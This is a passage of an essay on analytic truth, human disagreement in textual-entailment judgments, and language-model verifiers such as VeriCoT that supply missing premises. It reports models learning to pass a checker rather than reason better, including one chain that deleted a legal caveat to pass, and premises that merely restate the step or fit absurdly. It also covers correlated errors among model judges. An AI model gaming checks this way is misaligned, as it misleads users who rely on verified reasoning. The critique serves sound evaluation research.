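Putnam's rule therefore excludes "Cats are animals" from the background, so the verifier would reject the step from "Tibbles is a cat" to "Tibbles is an animal", which hardly anyone would want. The sensible response is to admit "Cats are animals" as a well-established fact, which means giving up the policy of admitting only what is true by meaning.

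### Does understanding justify belief?

Paul Boghossian's *Analyticity Reconsidered* (1996) distinguishes two ideas that philosophers had both called analyticity. A sentence is analytic in the metaphysical sense if its meaning alone makes it true, and in the epistemic sense if understanding it is enough to justify believing it.

Boghossian rejects the metaphysical notion. Michael Devitt, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues against it that the meaning of "bachelor" links "All bachelors are unmarried" to "All unmarrieds are unmarried", but the first sentence is true only because the second is, and a fact about the word "bachelor" doesn't make the second true. Some philosophers, including Gillian Russell, still defend the metaphysical notion. A verifier can probably do without the notion, since its designer needs to know whether she may rely on a statement, not what makes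 it true.

Under the epistemic notion, a verifier might admit a statement if understanding it is enough to justify anyone in believing it. This would also explain why reasoners leave such statements out, since any reader who understood the words would already be justified in believing them.

Boghossian argues in *Postscript* that we know without experiment that nothing is red and green all over, but that understanding the two colour concepts isn't enough to know it. Someone could have the concept of red without the concept of green, so the concept of red can't contain a rule about green. The same goes for green, and since having both concepts is just having each of them, having both doesn't supply the rule either. A verifier would therefore need some reason beyond the two concepts to accept "The light is red all over, so it is not green."

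Timothy Williamson attacks what *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes as a "strict" link between understanding and belief, on which nobody can grasp the concept *vixen* without assenting to the thought that vixens are female foxes. His counterexamples are experts who learned a word in the normal way and later developed theoretical doubts. Suppose a logician thinks that "Every vixen is a female fox" is true only if there are some vixens, and a conspiracy theory has convinced her that there have never been any foxes. She rejects the sentence, but Williamson writes, in a line Boghossian quotes, that "the last thing our expert needs is a language lesson", since she would do well on any vocabulary test.

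(This logician could accept the formula ∀x (Vixen(x) → Female(x) ∧ Fox(x)), which is true in standard logic even if there are no vixens. She disagrees only with the English sentence.)

Williamson also gives a real example, in which some epistemologists deny that knowing something requires believing it. A verifier that accepts "Ann knows the door is locked, so she believes it is locked" relies on a claim they reject, and they don't seem to have misunderstood "know".

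Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, distinguishes finding an inference compelling on its own from accepting it all things considered. An expert might reject the rule that "A and B" entails "A" because she thinks it fails somewhere in quantum mechanics. If she still finds the step from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" compelling, she isn't a counterexample. If she doesn't find it compelling at all, and thinks others accept it only because society has trained them to, Boghossian doubts that she still means what we mean by "and". He challenges Williamson to describe a child who learns "and" properly but never finds the step at all plausible.

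The philosopher Paolo Casalegno came closer to meeting this challenge. He imagined a woman who can't make any inferences but can look at a scene and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. Boghossian answers that fully mastering "and" takes more than this, and that the example only replaces one required skill with another.

This reply is fairly convincing for "and", but the solver already handles that word. Verifiers need help with words like "vixen" and "parent". The reply rests on the theory that accepting certain inferences is part of understanding a word, and Boghossian agrees that this theory doesn't suit many concepts.

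He has also given up the claim that such inferences are justified simply because they are part of understanding. People can't tell by introspection which of their habits of inference belong to their understanding of a word and which come from other beliefs. The alternative is that understanding serves as evidence for a belief. He finds only one case of this reasonably clear, inferring a statement from an explicit definition, which is very close to Frege's method. He still thinks that understanding justifies some beliefs, but he finds it unclear how, and he now takes the old idea of a faculty of intuition more seriously.

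This leaves explicit definitions as the only case where a verifier can clearly apply the rule. Williamson's experts also give the verifier's operators a reason not to assume that a user who rejects a background statement has misunderstood its words.

### Inferences that need no added premise

Wilfrid Sellars and, later, Robert Brandom start from material inferences instead of statements. On their view, part of knowing what "murder" means is knowing that one may infer "Bill killed John" from "Bill murdered John". For Brandom, the sentence "If Bill murdered John, he killed him" puts into words a permission that speakers already recognize in practice. Adding the sentence to a verifier's background truths only records that permission.

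This suggests that a verifier could pass a step if the relevant community treats it as a good one. The rule is broad enough to cover the steps about murder and cousins as well as Sellars's step from rain to wet streets, and the verifier doesn't have to decide which of them depend on meaning and which on fact.

The rain example is hard to encode in a solver, though. Speakers who conclude from rain that the streets are wet withdraw that conclusion when they learn that someone has covered the street, but in classical logic an extra premise never makes a valid step invalid. If the designer adds "Whenever it rains, the streets get wet" to the background, a report that a covered street stayed dry in the rain contradicts it. To avoid this, she would have to list the exceptions, which speakers don't need to do.

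The designer now has to decide whose norms count. The usual and traditional Korean ways of counting age each belong to a community with good norms, so it is useful to ask which community a text containing "Charlie is at most 18" comes from. That question is often easier to answer than whether a premise is analytic.

Members of a single community sometimes disagree about what a word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an Ontario case about whether restricting marriage to heterosexual couples was constitutional. Both sides obtained affidavits from philosophers, one saying that the meaning of "marriage" was tied to heterosexuality and another saying that it wasn't. A survey of the inferences people accepted would have found both groups, but it wouldn't have settled which one the court should follow. Brandom doesn't equate a good inference with a popular one, since speakers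 can always ask one another for reasons, but somebody still has to choose which norms to build into a verifier.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models. They think it describes the models better than the more usual theory that a word's meaning is the pattern of contexts in which it appears. They also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, and connect the models' norms with a training method in which people rank alternative responses. A second model learns to predict these rankings by assigning scores, and developers then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. The scoring model learns by minimizing the average of

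−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score, x is the prompt, y₁ is the response people preferred and y₂ is the one they liked less. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, so the quantity is small when the preferred response scores much higher.

If Arai and Tsugawa are right, a verifier that asks a language model whether a premise is acceptable is partly relying on the judgments of the people who ranked the model's responses. But the formula includes only which response people preferred, not why. Choosing a response for its friendly tone affects the scores in the same way as choosing it for its reasoning, so the rankings are a poor record of which inferences people accept. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that Brandom's theory fits the models' internal workings imperfectly and that their claims need more empirical work.

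### Bachelors, cats and parents

The table applies the rules to three statements. The entries for parents are extrapolations, since these philosophers were writing about other examples.

| Admit a statement if ... | Bachelors are unmarried | Cats are animals | A parent is a biological or legal parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| speakers would not understand a denial | Yes | Disputed | No |
| it follows from a word's only criterion | Yes | No | No |
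| understanding it justifies believing it | Yes, given an explicit definition | No, if robot cats are conceivable | No |
| nobody could understand it and reject it | No, if Williamson is right | No | No |
| the community accepts the inference | Yes | Yes | Depends on the community |

"Cats are animals" is a disputed case under Grice and Strawson's test because Putnam and Katz would differently describe the discovery that the things we call cats are robots. For Putnam, the listener at first disbelieves that cats are robots and is then convinced, as with the child who understands the theory of types. Katz would say that anyone who calls the robots cats is using the word in a deviant way.

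The sentence about parents fails most of the rules for a simpler reason. If someone says "She was his parent, though not biologically or legally", listeners will usually assume she raised him. "Parent" also has more than one criterion in ordinary use, and an adoptive parent meets some but not others.

Suppose a school's rules say that only parents may collect a child. Rosa is bringing up her grandson Leo, but she is neither his biological nor his legal parent. If a verifier takes for granted that every parent is a biological or legal parent, it will accept the conclusion that Rosa may not collect Leo. Without that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. If the school uses "parent" for whoever is bringing up the child, the verifier has applied a definition that the school doesn't use. The school could instead define "parent" in its rules as a biological or legal parent. The assumption would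 then follow from an explicit definition, and even Quine would allow it for that document if the word were just shorthand.

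## Do people agree on what follows from the words alone?

Grice and Strawson's defence of analytic truth relies on people agreeing about new cases, and a rule based on a community's norms works only if the community shares them. To get correct answers for testing their programs, computer scientists have since collected hundreds of thousands of judgments about what follows from short English texts, but people often disagreed about which answers were correct.

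### The dispute over the PASCAL test

In 2005 PASCAL, a European research network, ran a competition in textual entailment, in which programs had to decide whether a short text implied a second sentence, the hypothesis. The organizers wanted to test how well programs understood language, separately from how much they knew about the world. Zaenen and colleagues liked this aim but wanted a clearer account of what counts as knowledge of language. They sorted the inferences that depend on an author's words into three kinds:

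- Entailments follow from what the author asserts. If Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was in Baghdad on Sunday night.
- Conventional implicatures are commitments that the author takes on without asserting them. "Kerry realized that Bush was right" commits the author to Bush having been right, and so does "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right".
- Conversational implicatures rest on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as she knows. If Sue says that she has four children, we conclude that she has no more than four.

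Conversational implicatures are awkward for a verifier because a writer can cancel them without contradiction. One of the paper's examples is "He certainly has three children", which a writer could follow with "In fact he has five". A verifier that translates the first sentence as "exactly three" will find a contradiction between the two. If it translates the sentence as "at least three", it will reject the step to "He doesn't have four", which most readers would accept.

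Zaenen and colleagues extended their doubts about leap years to all shared calendars and measurement systems, which depend on a common view of time and on Euclidean geometry. They thought it impossible to separate these from knowledge of language.

They also complained that the organizers had applied their own standard inconsistently. One text in the test was about a farmer who died after contact with cows suffering from "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease". The organizers decided this implied that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. But the text never spells out the abbreviation, which can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination, so the reader has to know which of the three is a disease.

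In another text, Kurt Cobain, the leader of the band Nirvana, comments on his "Teen Spirit" coda. The organizers decided that this did *not* imply that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana, although anyone who knows that people shorten the title to "Teen Spirit" could work it out. In both cases the reader has to connect a short name with a longer one, and it is hard to think of a principle that would allow this for the disease but not for the song.

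The computer scientist Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the organizers didn't need a stricter definition. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) summarizes his view that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and that programs should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The notice for a talk he gave that April in Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the goal as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes.

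*Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009), a dissertation that Manning supervised, gives an example of what this standard allows. A text says that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. MacCartney counts the inference as valid because an ordinary person would probably accept it. He adds that it isn't strictly logical, since it's possible that none of the airlines reported its costs.

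That standard is sensible for a search engine, whose users want to find the article about the airlines, but bad for a verifier that checks an auditor's reasoning, because the auditor may have to establish whether a company reported its costs. Still, most researchers followed Manning. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the field never formally settled the dispute, but the people who built later datasets preferred natural judgments to strict guidelines. Most of the evidence about agreement therefore comes from people who could use anything they knew.

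### What a reader would be justified in inferring

The best-known version of the organizers' definition was that a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) give several counterexamples in *Defining Textual Entailment*. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer that they are reading something, but the sentence doesn't entail that. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles has no extreme fear of bathing, though hardly any reader would think of this. Readers told that John entered a raffle with a million tickets would infer that he most probably lost, but the text doesn't entail that he did.

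They propose that a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically be *justified* in inferring the hypothesis from it. A reader would be justified in the inference about Charles even if she never made it. She wouldn't be justified in concluding outright that John lost. A verifier should reject that step too, since it would otherwise have to accept the same conclusion about every other ticket, and so conclude that nobody won.

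What a reader is justified in inferring depends on what she already knows. Chemists can infer "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", but most people don't know that these are two names for one compound. New Zealanders who read that Phil Rudd is from Tauranga can infer that he is from New Zealand. Korman and colleagues therefore make the final version of their definition relative to a group of users.

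This is useful advice for a verifier's designer, who can decide who the readers are and put what they typically know into the background. It would also have helped with the PASCAL test. Under the definition, whether the two hypotheses follow depends on whether readers know the disease and the song. But Korman and colleagues deliberately don't separate meaning from fact in their definition. They count "There are Algerians in France" as following from "There are Algerians in Paris", although someone who thought Paris was in Italy could believe the second without believing the first.

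The definition is less suitable for checking the steps themselves. Korman and colleagues point out that each line of a long proof can entail the next in their sense while the axioms don't entail the theorem, because an ordinary reader who saw only the axioms would have no justification for believing the theorem. A verifier that checks one step at a time needs a relation that holds between the premises and the final conclusion whenever it holds at every step, as logical entailment does.

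### Two groups of raters

When people disagree about an inference, some of them may have been careless. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied how often this explains the disagreement. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 raters. The raters assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was, from definitely false through undetermined to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

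If raters disagreed only out of carelessness, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer, while differences in interpretation should produce two or more curves. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of model to most of the ratings for each pair and tested them on ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. But 20% of the pairs had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. Collecting more ratings would therefore not remove this disagreement.

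In one of these pairs, the raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about whether a writer who uses "confess that" is committed to the truth of what was confessed. In Zaenen and colleagues' terms, this is a question about conventional implicature.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they saw more of the text, the opposite of what they had expected. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word with a related one, such as its opposite or a more general term. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw a whole paragraph followed by the new sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Most raters who saw only "boating" and "picnicking" thought one might or might not go with the other. Among those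 who saw a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group thought the two conflicted and a smaller group still thought the matter was open.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result exploratory, and some of the extra variance may be error because longer texts are harder to read. But tired raters should produce one wider bell curve, not two separate ones, and the evidence for separate groups also increased from words to sentences, though not significantly from sentences to paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that people fall back on standard interpretations when they see bare words, and that a paragraph gives them more to reason about in their own ways.

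### A hundred labels for each item

Most datasets of this kind have only a few labels per item and treat the majority label as correct. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, checked how well this works by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items came from SNLI and MNLI, two large datasets in which people read a short context and label a statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers chose these items because only three of their five original labels agreed.

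The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the chosen SNLI items and 32% of the chosen MNLI items. The items that changed make up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from, so most of the old labels are probably fine. But on a difficult item, five people can be a badly unrepresentative sample. For one item, three of the original five thought that a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music, while 93 of the new 100 chose "neither".

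Other items stayed divided. When the context was a person gliding under a huge parachute as the sun rose, 50 people thought it followed that the person was "falling to safety", and 50 chose "neither". These splits are fairly stable. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of people label 200 items from each dataset again, with 100 labels per item, and the two groups' majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items.

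Even items that looked unanimous hid some disagreement. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original labels had agreed. They measured the spread of the labels by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i. Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same label. It averaged 0.31 for these items, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items chosen for low agreement.

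### How many concepts of a finch are there?

People could also agree about an inference while attaching different concepts to the words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked about 1,800 Americans to compare either animals or politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others was more similar to it. They made 36 such choices, each of them twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

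Marti and colleagues then estimated how many different concepts of each animal or politician there were. Their statistical model divides people into groups with similar answers, and it starts with a preference for few groups. Before it takes any answers into account, the probability of a particular division of n people into groups of sizes x₁, ..., xₖ is

(x₁ − 1)! × ... × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

For four people, this gives a probability of 1/4 that they all share one concept and 1/24 that each has a different one. The model then updates these probabilities using people's answers. In the model, two people in the same group agree about 88% of the time, as often as people agreed with themselves, so it adds a group when people agree less often than that.

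With about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

A verifier rarely needs to know whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale. Two people can disagree about that because one is thinking of shape and the other of habitat, and still both accept that penguins are birds. In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about features, which are closer to what a verifier needs. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers. People disagreed about whether seals are graceful, though Marti and colleagues note that participants may have understood "graceful" differently.

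People also don't notice the variation, which is more worrying for designers. In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They guessed about two thirds almost regardless of the real figure, and most thought they were in the majority even when hardly anyone agreed with them. Their guesses rose only for answers that at least 80% of people shared.

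### Why people disagree

Suppose three people refuse to infer "He hit the fly forcefully" from "He swatted the fly". Ann thinks a light tap counts as swatting. Ben thinks swatting is nearly always forceful but won't accept an inference that could fail even once. Carla shares the usual concept of swatting but believes flies are so fragile that people usually swat them gently. Ann disagrees with other people about the meaning of a word, Ben about how certain an inference has to be, and Carla about a fact. A verifier's designer would want to treat these disagreements differently, but all three people might leave the slider in the middle.

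Some of these studies reduce the differences over certainty. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled each rater's answers to have the same average and spread, which corrects for people who push the slider to the ends more than others. Nie and colleagues gave annotators practice items on which more than 95% of people had agreed, corrected mistakes, and dropped anyone who made too many. This probably brought the annotators' standards closer together, but only on easy items. Neither method distinguishes Ann from Carla. Marti and colleagues showed that people answered consistently, so their results weren't just noise, but they acknowledge that they can't say which differences between people's concepts produced the groups.

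Researchers now usually call such disagreement "human label variation". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes it from annotation errors, which have causes such as carelessness or misunderstood instructions. Variation comes from real ambiguity or from differences between people, and the paper argues that researchers should not try to remove it.

One way to tell the causes apart is to ask people for their reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (November 2026) points out that an older dataset took its labels and explanations from different people. In two newer ones, LiveNLI and VariErr, the same person provides both. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts the explanations in these two datasets by the kind of reasoning they use. People who use the same kind of reasoning give similar explanations more reliably than people who only choose the same label. *LiTEx* (2025), which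 introduced the categories, concentrates on people who choose the same label for different reasons. Two people who both accept a step may therefore rely on different background statements, and a designer can't tell from a vote on the step which one to add.

Another approach is to follow the same annotators over many items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that VariErr's annotators differ in how often they use each label and in whom they tend to agree with. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a case study, where annotators' stable habits explained much of the disagreement, and difficult items alone could not explain it. Someone who chooses "neither" unusually often, whatever the topic, probably has Ben's strict standard, because she is unlikely to understand so many words in unusual ways. But two annotators who regularly agree could share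 a standard, a vocabulary or a set of beliefs.

So these methods can help identify people like Ben, but distinguishing Ann from Carla is harder. Explanations are of limited help, because people also use "means" for facts, as in "Rain means wet streets". It would be better to settle the facts first, as Carnap's linguist did by showing Karl a picture of a horse with a horn. A researcher could describe exactly how the man's hand moved and how hard it hit the fly, and then ask whether he swatted it. Ann would still say yes to a light tap, while Carla would have nothing left to disagree about. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Nie and colleagues, and Marti and colleagues did not ask such questions.

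### Is this the agreement that Grice and Strawson needed?

None of these experiments directly tests Grice and Strawson's claim that people largely agree about which sentences are *analytic*. The raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, and they could use any knowledge they had. They would presumably agree that someone in Paris is in France, even though that inference is not analytic.

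Some of the results still give Grice and Strawson some support. Four fifths of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs had no sizeable second group, and people agreed most when they saw only two words, which is the closest any of these experiments came to testing meaning alone. But a verifier doesn't fully benefit from this agreement, because the designer writes a postulate about two words in isolation and the verifier then applies it to whole paragraphs, where people agree least.

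The pairs that split raters into two groups are harder for Grice and Strawson to explain. They claimed that people hesitate over the *same* sentences, so the ratings for "swat" should have formed one group near the middle of the scale. Instead the ratings formed two groups, over a link between two ordinary words, where Grice and Strawson's argument most depends on agreement.

A designer who wants to use Grice and Strawson's rule could instead show people "He swatted the fly, but not forcefully" and ask them Grice and Strawson's question, which is whether they would disbelieve the speaker or fail to understand him. She should do this even when the answer seems obvious to her, because most participants in Marti and colleagues' study felt that they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them.

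## What happens when a language model supplies the missing premises?

Surveying people about every background statement would be slow, and a designer can't predict which statements a chain of reasoning will need. Several recent verifiers therefore ask a language model to write the missing premises during the check. VeriCoT (Feng et al., 2025) is the easiest to study because its paper includes the formulas for several complete examples.

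### How VeriCoT checks a chain

VeriCoT takes the reasoning one step at a time and keeps a growing stock of accepted formulas. Each step goes through up to four stages:

1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, which has "all" and "some" as well as "and", "or" and "not". If the existing vocabulary lacks something it needs, the model declares a new predicate or function and tries again, up to three times.
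2. A solver checks whether the accepted formulas contradict the new one.
3. If they don't, the solver checks whether they entail it. If they do, the step joins the stock.
4. If they neither contradict nor entail it, the language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. The program drops any premise that conflicts with the stock, and the solver checks whether the rest make the step follow. If so, the premises and the step all join the stock.

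A step can therefore fail in three ways. It is "untranslatable" if the model can't put it into logic, a "contradiction" if it conflicts with the stock, and "ungrounded" if the model can't find premises that support it. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure.

In the example about Charlie's age, the reasoner has to decide whether he qualifies for a benefit for children under 21 who live with a parent. The first step says that he was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The stock is still empty, so nothing entails this, but the model finds the same statement in the question and adds it as a premise. The second step, age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18, needs the premise

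∀x∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)),

from which the solver gets 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step says that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it entails this narrower one. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows without further premises.

Feng and colleagues add that if the reasoner had written "at most 15", the premise about ages would contradict the step, but their formulas don't give that result. An age of 14 is both at most 18 and at most 15, so the premise doesn't conflict with the wrong step, though it doesn't support it either. A contradiction would also need a lower limit, such as the premise that someone's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one. The slip is small, but it shows that the error a user sees depends on which premises the model wrote down.

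VeriCoT labels each premise with its source. It has no separate label for truths of meaning, and the paper gives "A father is a parent" as an example of common sense. The same label covers the premise that the mouse and the tiger in a puzzle are different animals, which a solver needs because two names can refer to one thing. It also covers the premise that Cx43 channels, protein channels in cell membranes, are a type of "connexin hemichannel". Quine would not have objected to the lack of a separate label, because he rejected a sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. But users can learn from the "common sense" label only that a premise came from neither the question nor the document, and most would need a biologist to check the one about Cx43.

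### What a pass is worth

Generated premises let many more chains pass on all three test sets (ProofWriter's puzzles, BioASQ's biomedical questions and SARA's tax-law questions). Feng and colleagues also report precision, the share of passing chains that reached the right answer. The table compares this with the share of failing chains that reached the right answer, which can be calculated from the other figures.

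| | Passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers among failures | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% | 80.0% |

A pass is good evidence on ProofWriter, whose puzzles depend little on background. On the biomedical questions, a chain that failed was almost as likely to be right as one that passed. Fewer than a hundred of those chains passed, so even that difference could be chance. (Without generated premises, precision was 100%, 57.1% and 50.0%, but so few chains passed that these figures mean very little.)

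Precision also depends only on the final answer, so a chain that reaches the right answer through a false premise counts as a success.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the chains and ran the verifier. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Both models date from 2024. Newer models would probably translate more steps correctly, so the method's pass rates would likely be higher today.

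A verifier's verdicts can also help improve the reasoning. When Claude received the details of a failed check and revised its chain of reasoning, pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Accuracy changed little, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two datasets.

Training gave a similar result. Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen to imitate the Claude chains that had passed. This brought its accuracy on ProofWriter to 51.1%, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains and 47.5% with no training. On BioASQ the figures were 79.7%, 78.5% and 77.4%. They then trained the model on pairs of chains for the same question to prefer the one that passed over the one that failed. Its pass rate rose from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter and from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ, but its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each.

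Choosing training examples by verdict therefore seems to help accuracy a little, while training on the verdict itself mostly teaches the model to pass the check. The model may be reasoning more clearly, or it may have learned to write steps whose gaps are easy to fill, and we can't tell which from these figures.

One of the revised chains is worrying. In a tax question, the model had noted that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. VeriCoT marked this step untranslatable because its logic can't express "might". The model then deleted the caveat, and the chain passed. The caveat probably didn't matter here, but a lawyer would not want an assistant that learns to omit every caveat of this kind.

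### A premise chosen because it works

VeriCoT's language model looks for a premise only when a step doesn't follow, and it is given the step that the premise has to support. It is easy to ask for support in the other direction too. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gives a model a premise and a claim and asks for two short chains of reasoning, one from the premise to the claim and one from the same premise to something neutral or contradictory. If a model can produce both, the chain to the claim is no evidence that the claim follows.

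The tax-law chain contains the worst kind of bridge, a premise that only restates the step it is meant to support. The step is that section 3306(c)(1) covers anyone who does agricultural labour, while the document states only that the section applies to agricultural labour. VeriCoT fills the gap with the premise that anyone who does agricultural labour is covered by the section. The premise has the same formula as the step, so the step follows automatically. VeriCoT labels the premise common sense, and it stays in the version that passed. But the scope of a tax provision depends on the rest of the statute, which may well contain exceptions.

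The consistency check is a weak defence against such premises, as the example of Samantha's red hair showed. Suppose the reasoner writes that Charlie is at most 15, and the model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, minus three. That premise is absurd, but it makes the step follow, and it is consistent with Charlie being born in 2005 and living with Bob.

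*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own verifier, which checks claims about logic-grid puzzles only for consistency and can accept a fabricated claim if it fits the earlier ones. The limit does less damage in these puzzles than in tax law, where a false statement may never contradict another claim. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a false claim about who owns the cat is likely to contradict a correct claim later. With hints about which unknown to tackle next, the system solved 97% of a set of 35 puzzles.

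The check can also miss a conflict among statements that the verifier has already accepted. In a BioASQ example, the question is whether connexin hemichannels can deliver drugs. The conclusion in the first version of the reasoning is that large therapeutic molecules can pass through them. Two of the premises are that hemichannels let through nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and that these molecules are heavier than that. The solver usefully reports a contradiction.

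In the revised chain, Cx43 channels let large molecules through, and Cx43 channels are hemichannels. The chain keeps both premises about weight, so a human reader would find the same conflict as before, yet this version passed. In the first version, *some* large molecule passes through a hemichannel, which the premises rule out. In the revision, *any* large molecule can pass through a Cx43 channel, which in standard logic is true if there are no large molecules. Under the paper's formulas, the accepted chain is consistent only if there are none.

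*Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains language models to use solvers, describes the general problem that a solver checks only the formulas it receives, so it may return a valid result for the wrong problem. In this case, a designer could easily have caught the error by requiring the solver to find a situation that contains at least one thing of every kind the reasoning mentions.

### What a judge of premises can catch

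Neither check tests whether a premise is true, so Feng and colleagues added an optional judge, a language model with a different prompt. The judge assesses whether the document supports a premise taken from it, and whether a commonsense premise is acceptable given the context and the step. They want it to catch premises such as "the sky is purple", which a bad step may depend on.

The judge rated 90.5% of the commonsense premises acceptable on ProofWriter, 93.0% on BioASQ and 83.9% on SARA. It rated fewer of them necessary for their steps (77.4%, 81.1% and 77.0%, respectively). An unnecessary premise does no harm if it is true, but it is one more thing for the user to accept.

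About one in six commonsense premises therefore failed in tax law, and a chain of reasoning may need several. If each premise independently had an 84% chance of being acceptable, about half of the chains with four premises would contain at least one bad premise.

Feng and colleagues take the ratings to confirm that the premises are high quality, but they don't compare the ratings with people's judgments. They also name only one model for running the verifier, so the same model probably wrote and rated the premises. Asking it again can catch a careless premise, but is much less likely to catch an assumption that the model would make every time.

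Such overlap is a known problem when language models grade answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. Judges therefore overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On one standard test the three were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8 items in 100. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong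 on an average of 0.64 items. At 7.7 times that rate, they are both wrong on about five, so the second judge misses more than half of the first one's mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models ρ was 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Small open models made quite different errors from the leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07, but they were also wrong much more often. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was still below the 93.3% that the three models above reached by themselves.

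These judges were comparing responses, and nobody has shown that the correlation is the same for background premises. It could well be higher, because the text that models learn from mostly leaves background unstated, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If one model assumes the usual way of counting age, another model will probably accept the assumption, although someone who counts in the traditional Korean way would object. The solver won't catch these shared errors either, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, shared errors that are consistent with one another leave no contradiction to detect.

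Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how often judges fail together. To build such a set, a verifier's designer would first have to define "acceptable" and then have people label some premises by that definition.

### Asking for both sides

A judge that has to say whether a premise is acceptable gives one answer, even if it could argue either way. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2025 paper, instead uses two separate prompts, one asking the model to verify a statement and the other asking it to refute the same statement. The idea comes from bilateralism, the view that understanding a statement requires knowing when to deny it as well as when to assert it.

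The program treats a statement as true if the model can verify it but can't refute it, and as false if the model can refute it but can't verify it. If the model can do both, the result is a "glut", and if it can do neither, a "gap". In the paper's example of a gap, the model can neither verify nor refute the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because that depends on who counts as having discovered it.

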